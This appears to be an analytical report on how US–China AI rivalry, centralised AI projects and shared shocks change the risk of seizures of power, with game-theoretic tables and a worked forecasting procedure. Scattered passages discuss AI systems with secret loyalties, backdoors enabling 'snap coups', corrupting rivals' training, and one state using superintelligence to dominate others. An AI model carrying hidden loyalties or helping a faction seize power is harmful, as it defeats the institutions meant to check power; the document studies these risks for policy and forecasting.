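A government that fears a foreign rival may take steps that raise the risk of a seizure of power at home. If American officials believe that China is about to build decisive military AI, they may accept secret programmes, a single national AI project, hastily automated weapons and emergency powers over companies, each of which concentrates power and which they would otherwise refuse. Chinese officials who fear the United States face the same temptation. Unlike contagion, this effect doesn't depend on an earlier seizure, so it can raise the chance of the first one.

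### From foreign threats to domestic power

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour such a race assume that superintelligence would let one state overwhelm all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any American institution that tried to restrain the people controlling it. Those people might run a company, a government project or part of the security establishment, and if they attempted a coup, it would be far more likely to succeed.

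A race would add to the danger because the project would have to be fast and secret, with no public input. AI that replaced soldiers would need principles that override illegal orders from its operators, and a race might leave too little time and openness to work them out.

The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that rivals could then keep pace, so no state would gain a decisive advantage. But taking over one's own state requires much less force than defeating a nuclear power, since coups have succeeded with a minority of the army. The risk of a domestic takeover could therefore rise even if no state gained a decisive advantage over its rivals.

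Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how merging AI projects would make a coup easier. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the tasks people do.) With no competitors at home, a single project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could more easily keep them for themselves. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty in its systems. The project would also work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

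A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies sell access to its models, but these would be policy choices that a later leader could reverse. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would do more harm than good. It also thinks an American merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, which would link the two countries' risks.

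### Evidence from 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Over almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024, the teams typically formed two national blocs. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalised a company, while the American government more often formed a partnership with one. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, usually through these nationalisations or partnerships.

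The American partnerships often left the company with the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the government provided military protection. That would give enormous power to executives whom voters cannot remove. In quite a few games, American companies also agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies.

Players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one team with substantial AI resources usually broke the agreement. Facilitators asked almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety reasons, and none did.

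These games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. American attempts at nationalisation had to pass an extra test representing opposition in Congress or the courts, so the game's rules partly produced the finding that nationalisation is easier in China. Most players were from the United States and Europe and had to imagine how Chinese leaders would behave.

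The games show that people who know the subject often see centralisation as a natural response to a race. They provide no estimate of how much centralisation raises the chance of a coup, because they were about who builds advanced AI, not who controls the government.

### American and Chinese policy in 2026

American policy in 2026 centralised only some things, and the military moved furthest. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Blogger Jackie Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) points out that the strategy treats an AI arms race as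 an established fact and has a classified annex.

Hegseth used rivalry to justify speed and accepted less reliable AI as a result. His words do not show how many soldiers AI has since replaced, or whether military systems would put the law above one person's orders.

Commercial AI development remained decentralised. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, favours private innovation over heavy regulation. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order disclaims any authority to require licences for developing or distributing models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days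 before other partners get them. The order is far from the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024.

On 12 June the government showed how much power it already had by imposing the restriction mentioned earlier on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic then needed a licence to provide them even to its own foreign employees. The company took both models offline worldwide, and public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unsettled whether export law covers access to a model that stays on American servers.

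The restriction followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards, so rivalry with China may not have been the reason. It still shows how quickly officials can cut off access to leading models. If a similar order exempted the government, officials would have exclusive access to some of the strongest AI in the country, which is one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup.

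A company can also act as a check on the government by refusing to allow certain uses of its AI. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September, although another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation. Courts can therefore still review such decisions, but other companies have seen what may happen to them if they refuse.

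Beijing could centralise AI with fewer legal changes. The party already commands the army, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the Chinese state intervenes in private companies more often. China does not seem to have merged its AI developers, since Gul counted dozens of strong ones in 2026. The investigation of China's most senior general in January 2026 may have had nothing to do with AI, but it left fewer people who could object to how Xi Jinping uses military AI.

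### A two-state game

Suppose that centralising control of AI raises a state's risk of a seizure of power over a decade from 4% to 10%, and that each government centralises only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in this position, and illustrate it with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap these last two scores. As printed, they would make holding back always better, which contradicts the text.) If a government thinks its rival will race with probability q, its expected score is 10(1 − q) for holding back and 2(1 − q) + q for racing. Racing is therefore better only if q is above 8/9, or about 89%.

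Either outcome can sustain itself, so a forecaster has to estimate which one the governments will reach. The table assumes that seizures are independent once both governments have chosen their policies.

| Policies | Chance in each state | At least one seizure | Seizures in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government centralises | 4% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Both centralise | 10% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Equal odds of the two outcomes above | 7% on average | 13.4% | 0.6% |
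| Independent risks of 7% each | 7% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

Averaging each state's risk and treating the states as independent gives almost exactly the right total risk. The two governments' policies are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between seizures is only 0.014 because a seizure remains unlikely in each state even if both centralise.

Rivalry matters far more through its effect on the level of each state's risk than through the correlation between the states' risks. A forecaster who ignored the effect on level and used 4% for each state would get a total of 7.8%, not much more than half the correct figure. Each ten-point increase in the chance that both governments centralise adds 1.1 points to the total, about twelve times the error from ignoring the correlation. Correlation would become important only if centralising were far more dangerous. If centralising raised each state's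 risk from 4% to 44%, the total would be 38%, whereas the independence formula would give 42%.

The result also depends on whether governments prefer mutual restraint. If each would rather race alone than have both hold back, and would also rather race than be left behind, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each then centralises regardless of what it expects the other to do, and the total is 19%.

Katzke and Futerman reject this because racing risks war, loss of control over the AI and the end of the state's own political system. But they treat each state as a single actor that wants its political system to survive. A president who expected to control the national AI project might see weaker checks on his power as a benefit. Governments may therefore be less willing to hold back than their model implies.

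Fear can also push rival states to race when both would be better off holding back. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. A US government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. An agreement both sides could verify might change that decision by lowering the 20%. A larger American lead might also change it. Forethought expects such a lead would reduce the US incentive to race, though it could make China more anxious.

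### When one seizure rules out another

A first seizure of power might also prevent a second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could neutralise its opponents and forcibly stop all other AI programmes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also suggests that the first project might block rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force.

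If someone seized the leading state and used its AI in this way, the other states would lose their independence before anyone could seize power in them separately. Seizures in different states would then be mutually exclusive, and the probability of at least one seizure would equal its upper limit, the sum of the single-country probabilities. With two states at 10% each, it would be 20%, compared with 19% if the seizures were statistically independent.

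Each 10% must already allow for the chance that the other state is seized first. In the earlier example, each of two states had a hazard of 1% a year. Estimating each state's ten-year risk as if the other did not exist gives 9.5% for each and 19% in total, but the correct total is 18.1%.

Dominance would also have to be complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would give that state sweeping advantages but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Under subnuclear dominance, China could remain independent of a dictator in Washington, and a separate seizure of power in Beijing would still be possible.

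The chance of a second seizure also depends on how long dominance takes to establish. If it took two years and the other state's hazard stayed at 1% a year, the chance of a second seizure in that time would be only 2%. But the AI that made the first seizure possible might reach the other state at about the same time. If it raised the hazard there to 20% a year, the chance of a second seizure before dominance would be 33%.

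One state could also dominate the others before anyone had seized power in it, which would change the chance of a first seizure. Suppose one of the two states achieves dominance at the end of year five, and the risk of a separate seizure in the other falls to zero. If the dominant state's hazard stays at 1% a year, the ten-year chance of a first seizure falls from 18.1% to 13.9%. If its hazard doubles, the chance stays at 18.1%, and if it triples, the chance rises to 22.1%.

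Amadori and colleagues give a reason to expect a large increase in risk. Whoever controlled superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority, so "snap coups" would be possible inside the winning state. An engineer or hacker might stage one by inserting a backdoor into the system.

A first seizure might instead put other governments on guard. Like contagion, this effect would come too late to change the chance of at least one seizure.

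### Does foreign conquest count?

Whether seizures are mutually exclusive also depends on how a forecaster classifies foreign rule. If a dictator in one leading state conquers another, power in the conquered state becomes as concentrated as it would be after a coup, but nobody there has broken the state's rules to gain control.

The definition used so far covers a person or group who escapes a state's own limits on power. It makes sense to exclude direct rule by a foreign government and estimate its probability separately. If local politicians or officers take power illegally with foreign help, even military help, their takeover should count because they have broken their own country's rules.

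Counting conquest as a seizure in the conquered state greatly raises the chance of two seizures, but does not change the chance of at least one if conquest always follows a seizure in the conquering state. Suppose each of two states has a 10% chance of a domestic seizure, the two seizures are mutually exclusive, and half of them lead to the conquest of the other state. The chance of at least one seizure is 20% under either definition, while the chance of two is 10% if conquest counts and zero if it does not.

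| | Conquest does not count | Conquest counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each state | 10% | 15% |
| Chance in both states | 0% | 10% |
| Chance in at least one | 20% | 20% |

Counting conquest can raise the total if the conquering government has not itself been seized. For example, an elected American government might use superintelligence to impose its rule on China. Nobody would have seized power in Washington, but Chinese citizens would live under a foreign government they could not remove. A total that excludes conquest would miss this harm, which is another reason to estimate conquest separately.

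### Would the threat of sabotage protect democracy?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent a strategic monopoly through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and, if those failed, physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect.

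The threat of sabotage would help prevent the concentration of domestic power mainly by giving leaders less reason to merge their country's AI companies into a single government project. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise such a project as a bid for monopoly, and warn that AI-driven surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". The threat would also help states to demand inspections of each other's data centres.

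However, inspectors would be looking for AI that threatened other states. AI that was loyal to a president and powerful enough to take over the US government, but no danger to China, might not concern them. A foreign government would have little reason to sabotage it, and might even prefer a weakened American democracy.

A permanent threat of sabotage could also strengthen the executive by giving governments reasons to restrict access to data centres, keep their plans secret and let a few officials respond without consulting anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing large data centres far from cities to protect civilians, but a small force might find a few remote sites easier to control.

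In the two-state game, suppose deterrence lowers the chance that both governments centralise from 50% to 20%. The total risk then falls from 13.4% to 10.1%. But if the secrecy and emergency powers that come with deterrence also raise the risk in a state that does not centralise from 4% to 6%, the total risk is 13.1%, which erases almost all of the benefit.

Others doubt that threats of this kind would keep the peace. In quite a few Intelligence Rising games, the team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying the most advanced AI. This supports the prediction that rivals would resort to sabotage, but the prospect of an attack had not deterred the leader. Before the proposal appeared, Katzke and Futerman also expected attacks on data centres, but they thought these could lead to war between great powers. They favour a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. Hendrycks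 and colleagues argue that states would break a treaty for a voluntary halt unless it were backed by the threat of force.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) objects more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is particularly uncertain for domestic politics, because the AI that a government builds to match its rivals might also let it govern without a civil service, which nuclear weapons cannot do. If deterrence failed and a war began, the United States and China would both have reasons to adopt emergency powers at the same time, and their rivalry would have produced a common shock.

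### Does competition preserve checks on power?

Competition between companies can protect a country from a seizure of power. If several American companies have similar AI, no executive has exclusive access to the best systems, and rivals have both the skill and the incentive to expose a secret loyalty. People opposing a takeover can also buy AI. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, warns against letting one project get ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project shared between countries, but raises the concern that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development.

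Competition also increases some risks. Companies racing each other have less time to build safeguards against coups. A government that one company refuses can turn to another, so competition may make a company's refusal less effective at limiting military uses. Competition also puts more executives in a position to try to seize power. If four projects, all equally risky, replace a single project, the total risk of a seizure falls only if each is less than about a quarter as likely to lead to one as the single project was. That seems plausible if none of the four has a large lead, but nobody has measured it.

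A foreign rival limits how far a usurper's power can reach, and people in the captured state might find refuge or support abroad. A rival's intelligence service might also discover a plot, though it could exploit the plot instead of exposing it. These benefits mostly reduce the harm after a seizure of power. Before a seizure, fear of the rival is the main argument for merging companies and automating the army, so competition between states can eliminate competition within them.

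After running the games, the facilitators came to think that an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical to a good outcome. It would give each government less reason to centralise and would leave other states free if one state were seized. But it would have to bind whoever controlled the most powerful AI, including someone who had already broken the rules at home.

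## How can a joint estimate be built and tested?

A forecaster can combine shared shocks, rivalry and each state's own risk in one estimate by describing a few possible futures and calculating the total risk in each. The arithmetic fits on a small spreadsheet, but choosing the inputs and finding out whether they were good are harder.

### The procedure

1. Define the event, list the states and set the window, with rules for borderline cases.
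2. Choose a few scenarios that would change the risk in several states. Exactly one of them must come true, so their probabilities add up to 100%.
3. For each scenario, estimate each state's chance of a seizure during the window if no other leading state has one first.
4. Within each scenario, multiply together the states' chances of avoiding a seizure. Subtract the result from 100% to get the chance of at least one.
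5. Average these totals across the scenarios, weighting each by its probability. Do the same for the chance of two or more seizures.
6. Change the inputs one at a time and recalculate.

Vague definitions cause problems even for events that are much easier to observe than a seizure of power. The forecasting platform Metaculus built its *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. The index has 39 questions about observable U.S. events, including whether an active-duty senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive job in 2025–2026. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a former vice admiral met the criteria in January 2026 by filing to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active service. Months later, Metaculus forecasters still gave the event a 7% chance when two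 AI forecasters pointed out that it had already happened.

Disagreements of this kind affected much of the index. The correlation between the platform's forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, when some events might already have met the criteria, compared with 0.88 for 2027–2028.

The scenarios must not overlap. In the example below, a severe shock during a race belongs to the shock scenario, so the forecaster has to judge the two dangers together. Adding their separate effects could give too low a figure. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), economists at the International Monetary Fund, found that strains such as low growth, high inflation and conflict make coups more likely and amplify each other when they coincide.

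The condition in step 3 excludes contagion between the leading states from the estimate. This is correct for the chance of at least one seizure, but a forecaster who expects imitation should raise the chance of two or more.

### A worked example

The inputs below are invented for illustration and cover ten years. In the tight race, the United States and China both centralise control of AI. The severe shock could be a war, a deep slump or a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

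| | Calm | Tight race | Severe shock | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| United States | 2% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| China | 2% | 6% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Each of three other states | 1% | 2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| At least one of the five | 6.8% | 18.6% | 59.2% | 15.6% |
| Two or more of the five | 0.2% | 1.3% | 17.9% | 2.3% |

The chance of at least one seizure in each scenario is

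Calm: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99³ = 6.8%

Tight race: 1 − 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.98³ = 18.6%

Severe shock: 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90³ = 59.2%

and the aggregate probability is

0.60 × 6.8% + 0.30 × 18.6% + 0.10 × 59.2% = 15.6%

The chance of two or more seizures is the chance of at least one minus the chance of exactly one. In the severe shock, the United States is the only state with a seizure in 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90³ = 17.5% of cases. The same calculation gives 10.2% for China and 4.5% for each of the other three, so the chance of exactly one seizure is 41.3%. The chance of two or more is therefore 59.2% − 41.3% = 17.9%. The severe shock has a 10% chance, but it accounts for more than three-quarters of the overall 2.3% chance of two or more seizures.

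A forecaster who used the weighted averages and assumed independence would get 1 − 0.934 × 0.95 × 0.978³ = 17.0% for at least one seizure and 1.2% for two or more. One who considered only the calm scenario would get 6.8% for at least one. Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate for at least one seizure 1.4 percentage points too high, while ignoring the race and the shock makes it 8.8 points too low.

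### How much do the inputs matter?

The next table changes one input at a time. When the chance of a race or a shock changes, the chance of the calm scenario adjusts to keep the total at 100%. The last two columns include only the United States and China.

| Change | At least one of five | Two or more of five | United States or China | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
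| Chance of severe shock is 5% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| Chance of severe shock is 20% | 20.8% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| Chance of tight race is 60% | 19.1% | 2.7% | 13.7% | 0.9% |
| Every risk in the calm scenario doubles | 19.5% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Every risk in the severe shock doubles | 18.4% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Independence, using the weighted averages | 17.0% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
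| Calm scenario only | 6.8% | 0.2% | 4.0% | Under 0.1% |

Which input deserves the most work depends on whether the forecaster needs the chance of at least one seizure or the chance of two or more. Doubling the risks in the calm scenario raises the chance of at least one seizure more than doubling them in the severe shock does, because a severe shock already makes at least one seizure likely. But the severe-shock risks matter far more for the chance of two or more. Adding a fourth smaller state, to match the six-state list, would raise the total by about 1.5 points.

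The calculation also assumes that the states are independent within each scenario. Without that assumption, the same single-state figures are consistent with any total from 6.6% to 18.2%. Most of that range lies below the estimate of 15.6%, so if the assumption is wrong, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

A forecaster can test this assumption by splitting a scenario. Suppose the severe shock is equally likely to be moderate or extreme. The American risk is 10% in a moderate shock and 50% in an extreme one, China's is 5% or 35%, and each other state's is 2% or 18%. These risks average to the original figures, but the chance of at least one seizure falls to 14.7% and the chance of two or more rises to 2.7%. If a split changes the results much more than this, the forecaster needs more scenarios.

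### Common mistakes

It is easy to count a shock twice. In the example, if the calm column contained the full probabilities, such as 6.6% and 5.0%, adding the other two scenarios would raise the total from 15.6% to 21.7%.

Another mistake is to assign a worldwide estimate to every country. If the chance of a seizure anywhere in the world is 10%, assigning 10% to each of five states and combining them gives 41%. A worldwide figure is useful as a check, because the combined chance for a few states cannot exceed it if both cover the same event and window.

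Using scenarios gives each pair of states its own correlation, which avoids the mistake of applying one correlation to every pair. In the example, the correlation is 0.08 for the United States and China, 0.06 for the United States and each smaller state, and 0.03 for any two smaller states. These figures link the United States more closely to China than to its allies, which contradicts the earlier judgement about their AI links. A forecaster who accepts that judgement should add a scenario that affects only the United States and its allies, such as a serious flaw in an American model that all their governments use.

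### Asking forecasters for the inputs

Experts can help choose the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a method in which experts build simplified networks of linked questions about a complex topic. The institute tried it on AI risk from 2022 to 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. For seizures of power, an interviewer could ask which development before 2030 would most change the expert's estimate for 2036, how likely that development is, and what the estimate would become if it happened. The answers would give a scenario, its probability and the risk within it.

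Asking directly about every combination of states would take more questions than using scenarios. *ParlayMarket* (2026), a proposal for betting markets on joint outcomes, notes that the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Five states have 32 combinations, which require 31 probabilities. Three scenarios require at most 17 probabilities, two for the scenarios and one for each state in each scenario. *ParlayMarket* avoids asking about every combination by tracking the dependence between pairs, but pairs alone do not determine the chance of at least one seizure among three or more states.

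It is still worth asking one direct question about the most important pair: if there is a seizure in the United States during the window, how likely is one in China? The worked example implies an answer. The chance of both is

0.60 × 2% × 2% + 0.30 × 8% × 6% + 0.10 × 30% × 20% = 0.77%

Dividing by the 6.6% chance of an American seizure gives 11.6%, compared with 5% for China overall.

Suppose a forecaster who supplied the example's inputs answers 30% instead. They may expect an American seizure to encourage one in China, or the scenarios may leave out a cause that the two states share. The interviewer can separate the two explanations by asking for the chance of a Chinese seizure if nobody in China learned of the American one or reacted to it. If the answer drops to about 12%, contagion explains the difference, and the scenarios need no change. If it stays at 30%, the scenarios need another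 shared cause. Adding one that accounts for the 30%, while keeping each state's overall risk the same, would lower the chance of a seizure in at least one of the two from 10.8% to 9.6%.

When several forecasters answer, averaging their probabilities that both seizures happen is safer than averaging their conditional probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the United States a 2% risk of a seizure, and China a 5% risk if one happens in the United States. Another gives 20% and 35%. Their probabilities that both happen are 0.1% and 7%, which average 3.55%. Averaging the American risks and the conditional risks separately, and then multiplying, gives only 11% × 20% = 2.2%. This understates the average because the forecaster who gives the higher American risk also gives the higher conditional risk.

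Forecasters may also ignore the condition. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists how likely various attacks on democratic norms were, and then how likely each was to succeed if someone tried it. The group warns that some people and AI systems may have answered the second question without assuming the attempt. One AI forecaster's written reasoning showed this error. The same mistake would be hard to notice in forecasts about seizures of power, because someone who ignored the American seizure and answered 5% for China would appear to believe the two risks were independent. Asking forecasters to explain their answers helps catch it.

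### How reliable are conditional forecasts?

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. On Metaculus, six forecasters estimated the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by February 2026. They gave 24% if the United States attacked Venezuela before 2026 and 14% if it did not. The attack and a coup both happened, so Metaculus could score the 24% forecast but annulled the other question. A forecast for China that assumes a seizure of power in the United States can never be scored if no such seizure happens.

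Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. A government that reads a high estimate might strengthen its safeguards and make the estimate wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that in some such cases no single forecast can be correct. Separate forecasts for each possible response can still be correct if publication affects the outcome only through the response and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. A forecaster could therefore publish one estimate for a future with new safeguards and another for a future without them.

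A set of forecasts is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with each other, and anyone can check this before the outcome is known. China's overall risk, for instance, must equal the average of its risk with and without an American seizure, weighted by the chance of each case. In the worked example, 11.6% × 6.6% + 4.5% × 93.4% = 5.0%.

AI forecasters often fail checks like this. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 AI models for the chances of related stock-market events, each in a separate session. They calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers at the stated odds, which would be zero if the answers were coherent. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the best model to 20% for the worst. Models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate, though the models differed much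 less in accuracy than in coherence.

In more detailed tests on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or when an irrelevant remark was added, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Even instructions to follow a sensible forecasting procedure made the answers less coherent. But the incoherence almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions about a stock at once.

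This suggests asking for the probabilities of all four possible outcomes for the United States and China side by side. In the worked example, they are 0.8% for seizures in both, 5.8% for the United States only, 4.2% for China only and 89.2% for neither. The evidence comes from daily stock returns and one model, so it may not apply to human judgements about political events, but the precaution takes very little effort.

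A forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong, like someone who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested older AI models on ten rules of probability. Models that followed the rules for conditional probabilities more closely tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of more than 0.9. But adjusting the forecasts to make them coherent did not make them more accurate. When answers conflict, asking the forecaster to reconsider is therefore better than changing the numbers until they fit.

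There is less evidence about how well people estimate joint probabilities. *ForecastBench* (2024), a continually updated test of forecasting ability, asked AI models for the joint probabilities of two events in half of their 1,000 questions. None of the 200 questions for people were joint, because experts' time is expensive. The institute that runs the test announced in 2026 that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results date from 2024, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the dispute. For seizures of power, the lack of human results on joint questions is a more important limitation than their age.

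### Current forecasts for the United States and China

The closest public figure for the United States comes from Bright Line Watch's July survey, in which political scientists gave an average 8% chance that in 2032 the country's leaders could not be voted out and would face no real checks. This is near the illustrative 6.6% above, but it describes the country in one year, and the survey came before the midterms. The same experts' past forecasts of specific threats have also been too pessimistic.

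Other questions cover steps that might lead to a seizure. Metaculus' *Trump to invoke Insurrection Act in 2025* (2025) reports that in November 2025, forecasters gave a 20% chance that the Trump administration would announce a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, before 20 January 2029. By mid-2026, estimates from experts, the platform and AI forecasters ranged from 4% to 11% for the shorter window of 2027–2028. The experts thought an announced suspension had a 60% chance of taking effect for at least a day.

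Polymarket's betting question on a Chinese coup attempt is a poor source for the China row. Orrery's *China coup attempt before 2027?* (2026) reports that on 18 May the market put the chance of an attempt by the end of 2026 at 3%. If the risk stayed constant, that would imply about a 39% chance over ten years, which is hard to believe. Betting markets often overprice unlikely events because betting against them ties up money for a small gain. The question also counts failed attempts, and it does not cover Xi Jinping escaping the party's remaining control.

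The Metaculus question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* counts a coup only if most of 14 listed sources unambiguously report it, so a gradual takeover would probably not qualify. There appears to be no public question on whether a seizure of power in Washington would change the risk of one in Beijing.

### Testing an estimate when the event is rare

A forecaster would learn very little by waiting for the outcome. Suppose they give the example's 15.6% total and the 6.8% from the calm scenario alone equal chances of being right. After ten years without a seizure, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 47.5%. A seizure would raise it to 70%.

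Common accuracy measures are also uninformative about rare events. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, has a similar weakness. If half the questions in a test are coin flips and half are events with a 5% chance, perfect foresight about the rare events improves the score only from 0.149 to 0.125. Forecasters should therefore score rare events separately.

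They can also test their methods on a wider set of countries, where seizures of power are more common. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024) repeats the same six-month question, so each window gives a new result. In one completed window, its 41 forecasters gave a final probability of 49%. One result is weak evidence, but results from many windows would show whether coups happen about as often as forecast. CoupCast, which covers the whole world, could provide many more forecasts if it resumes regular updates.

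Forecasters should also test how well they predict the number of coups in a year, since shared causes affect that number most. Africa had one successful coup in 2020, four in 2021, two in 2022, two in 2023, none in 2024 and two in 2025. If coups were independent and their rate constant, the variance of these counts should be close to their mean. Both are about 1.8, so the counts show no sign of clustering within the period. But six years are too few to rule out clustering, and this test cannot detect a shared cause that raised the risk in all six.

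Models that predict coups well in countries where they are frequent may not work as well for the leading AI states. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes student-built models tested on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor. The models gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 or the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023, both of which began with disputes over elections. The students suggest also measuring how far a country's risk has risen above its own usual level. This measure flagged Haiti in 2024, but that is their only example, and a more sensitive warning system will also produce more false alarms.

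Including failed coup attempts roughly doubles the number of events, because only about half of the attempts in the 1950–2010 data on contagion succeeded. A forecaster can then estimate the chance of an attempt separately from its chance of success, as Bright Line Watch does for smaller threats to democracy. However, even attempts are rare in the leading states.

Smaller changes happen often enough that forecasts of them can be tested within a few years. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred. Such changes can also show which scenario is unfolding. Suppose a forecaster expects new emergency powers over AI companies within two years in 5% of calm futures, 40% of tight races and 60% of severe shocks. If governments adopt such powers, the chance of the calm scenario falls from 60% to 14%, and the total in the worked example rises from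 15.6% to 28.5%. If they do not adopt them, the total falls to 12.2%. These figures ignore the two years that have passed. The forecaster can check the predictions about emergency powers, but not the assumed risk of a seizure within each scenario.

Forecasters need to choose these indicators before the window opens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* notes that the index's creators wrote its questions in 2025 and then checked how many of the events had occurred in 2021–2024. They may have chosen threats that were new in 2025, which would make the earlier years look safer than they were.

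The index also covers only the United States, so forecasters cannot use it to test whether risks rise together across countries. They would need to ask the same questions about every leading state, such as whether its leader has gained emergency powers over AI companies or taken personal command of military AI. If these changes tended to happen in the same years, it would be evidence of a shared cause or of governments reacting to each other, even if no seizure of power followed.
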